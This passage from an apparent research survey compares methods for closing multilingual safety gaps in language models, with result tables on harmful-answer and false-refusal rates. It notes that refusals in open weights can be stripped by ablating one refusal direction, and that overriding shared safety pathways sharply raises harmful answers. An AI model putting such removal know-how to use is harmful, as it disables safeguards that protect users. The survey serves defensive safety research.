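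For example, a neuron with weights (1, 1) outputs 3 for a harmful Bengali input of (1, 2) and 1 for a harmless input of (1, 0). If the English version of the harmful request gives 7, changing the weights to (1, 3) raises the Bengali output to 7 and leaves the harmless output at 1. AlphaSteer uses the same idea to avoid changing harmless activations, but it steers activations while the model runs instead of editing the weights.

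Liang and colleagues compared their edit with the method from *MPO* (2025), a form of preference training that uses the model's preference for safe answers in its dominant language as the target for other languages. The table gives the number of unsafe answers to 313 harmful requests.

| Model | Method | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 6 | 79 | 110 | 39 |
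| Llama-3.2-3B | Weight edit | 4 | 34 | 65 | 46 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MPO | 4 | 50 | 91 | 36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Both | 2 | 30 | 58 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 16 | 39 | 98 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Weight edit | 3 | 9 | 60 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MPO | 6 | 8 | 25 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 0 | 2 | 11 | 11 |

The edit helped in most languages but made results slightly worse in Hebrew in both Llama models tested. Mathematics and knowledge scores changed by less than half a point in Qwen2.5-7B, while Qwen2.5-3B lost 2.3 points on knowledge. The choice of harmless examples strongly affected the results. When Liang and colleagues used only one of their two sets in Llama-3.2-1B, the mathematics score fell almost to zero and the rate of harmful answers rose from 28% to 69%. The main results include no test of false refusals.

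In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) edit attention heads instead. For each language, they find the heads that contribute most to harmful answers and adjust them slightly. They report large reductions in policy violations across high-, medium- and low-resource languages in models including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, without loss of overall performance. Editing by language could help a developer reduce harmful answers in Swahili with less effect on French, if the two languages rely on different heads.

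### Training the shared safety pathways

*Who Bridges Safety?* describes a method that falls between weight editing and full retraining. The researchers looked for neurons that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two were active together on harmful requests, or if resetting one changed the other. They call these links safety pathways. Some of the English pathways also appear in other languages.

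One experiment tested whether the shared pathways matter by replacing their activations with the averages for harmless requests. In Qwen3-8B, this raised harmful answers on one test from 33% to 92%. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways had almost no effect.

The repair trained only the weights associated with the English pathways, using harmful English requests paired with refusals, along with translations of both. The next table shows the rate of harmful answers on MultiJail, a multilingual test of harmful requests.

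| Weights trained | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 31.9% | 28.1% |
| Random pathways, under 1% of weights | 9.6% | 9.0% | 26.9% |
| All weights | 8.7% | 8.9% | 24.5% |
| Low-rank adapter | 2.5% | 5.9% | 24.9% |
| Safety pathways, under 1% of weights | 2.5% | 5.0% | 8.3% |

The choice of weights made a large difference in Qwen3-8B. In Llama, random pathways produced about 85% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from the training data. In Gemma, an ordinary low-rank adapter did just as well. The paper's tables give conflicting starting rates for Qwen3-8B, so the size of that model's improvement is uncertain.

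Translated examples also helped. With English examples alone, Qwen3-8B still gave harmful answers to 23.4% of MultiJail requests. But some of the gain carried over to languages left out of training. When the researchers excluded one language at a time from Gemma's training data, the average rate of harmful answers in the excluded languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

False refusals on XSTest fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B, the model with the most to gain from choosing the right weights. Qwen3-8B's increase, from 4 to 14 refusals on 250 safe prompts, is unlikely to be chance. XSTest is in English, so it does not measure false refusals in Bengali or Swahili.

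### Templates with harmful and harmless versions

Neuwinger and colleagues address false refusals through the training data. They take a harmful English request, replace the words that make it harmful with labelled blanks, and translate the template. They then fill the blanks with harmful terms, harmless ones or local names. Translation models refuse the template less often than the full request, and the training data includes similarly worded requests with both harmful and harmless meanings.

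They produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English requests, and trained on 2,000 of the original requests and their variants. They fine-tuned each model on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, then applied DPO to answers the model had written. Each cell below gives the rate or score before and after both stages. The first two columns use a separate set of requests in 60 languages.

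| Model | Harmful answers | False refusals | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3%, then 1.4% | 10.3%, then 6.3% | 61.6%, then 61.7% | 63.3%, then 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3%, then 1.3% | 23.2%, then 6.0% | 70.2%, then 64.0% | 80.2%, then 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5%, then 2.9% | 2.7%, then 19.8% | 67.1%, then 62.3% | 83.0%, then 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9%, then 2.0% | 4.5%, then 5.3% | 72.0%, then 63.6% | 84.0%, then 68.5% |

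Both Apertus models improved on harmful and harmless requests at once, but Olmo did not. All four models lost between 7 and 16 points in school mathematics, and Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instructions in the training mix contributed to this loss. The models improved nearly as much in languages absent from training as in the others.

The false refusal rates may be overestimated, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Many of the disputed prompts seemed harmful in some contexts.

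### Making refusal harder to remove

A repair made in the weights is included when an open model is released, but someone with the weights can still ablate the refusal direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes part of this weakness to repetitive training examples. If nearly every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", each example pushes the model's activations in a similar direction, so ablating that one direction can undo much of the training's effect.

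Labunets measured this concentration with stable rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors effectively spans. For the first tokens of the refusals in a training set, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. If every refusal starts with the same token, the stable rank is 1, and if four tokens each start a quarter of the refusals, it is 4.

In the main training test, Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with five sets of refusals, which used 1, 4, 8, 12 and 16 different first tokens. Labunets trained a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B on each set until it refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more varied first tokens used more directions to refuse, and a single ablation removed fewer of their refusals.

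This is early evidence from one small model, with English data and an attack that removes only one direction. Labunets does not regard varied openings as a complete defence. Multilingual training might offer similar protection, since refusals in different languages begin with different tokens. But in existing models, ablating one English direction removed most refusals in many languages.

### Choosing a repair

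The results do not support a ranking of these methods. Unmodified Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 10% of requests in RefusEU, 16% in the template study's 60-language test and 35% in a five-language version of MultiJail. A final rate of 2% on one test could therefore reflect a smaller improvement than 5% on another. The weight-editing and pathway studies both compare against MPO, but they use different models, requests and judges, so MPO cannot serve as a common baseline. None of these studies tests the few-shot gate from Aziz and colleagues.

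Practical requirements are easier to compare.

| Method | Data in the target language | Work beforehand | Added cost at use | Side effects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with an English direction | None | Averages over a few hundred requests | A small calculation per token | False refusals, sometimes severe |
| Few-shot gate | 64 labelled requests | Averages and a small classifier | At most 2.2% more time | False refusals in some languages |
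| Consistency loss | Translated requests | An addition to safety training | None | Limited loss of usefulness |
| Sparse weight editing | Translated harmful and harmless requests | One direct calculation | None | Hebrew less safe in two models |
| Safety pathways | Translated harmful requests and refusals | A search for pathways, then training | None | More false refusals in one of three models |
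| RefusEU | 2,889 requests, each with two answers | Training on 12 to 24 large processors | None | Replies in the wrong language |
| Template training | Many harmful and harmless variants | Two stages of training | None | Weaker mathematics |

Steering is also the easiest repair to reverse. A developer can switch it off, or change its strength for one language, without changing the model's weights. A weight change affects every request, although a developer who keeps the old weights can restore them.

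Steering suits a developer who runs the model, needs a quick fix and has evidence that the model already separates harmful from harmless requests in the language. Retraining is better for a model that will be released openly, because steering happens in the software that runs the model and downloaded weights do not include it. Retraining is also better if the model cannot write a coherent refusal in the language. If the model barely understands the language, safety examples alone are unlikely to be enough. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that translating requests into English and the answers back improved the 8B model's replies in lower-resource languages, but this requires two translations for every exchange and can lose the harmful meaning of a request.

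A developer could also steer the model while collecting data for retraining. The same direction may still work after retraining, since Labunets found that refusal directions stayed closely aligned across later stages of OLMo's training. But the steering strength may need to be reduced, because a retrained model that already refuses more often will start refusing harmless requests at a lower strength.
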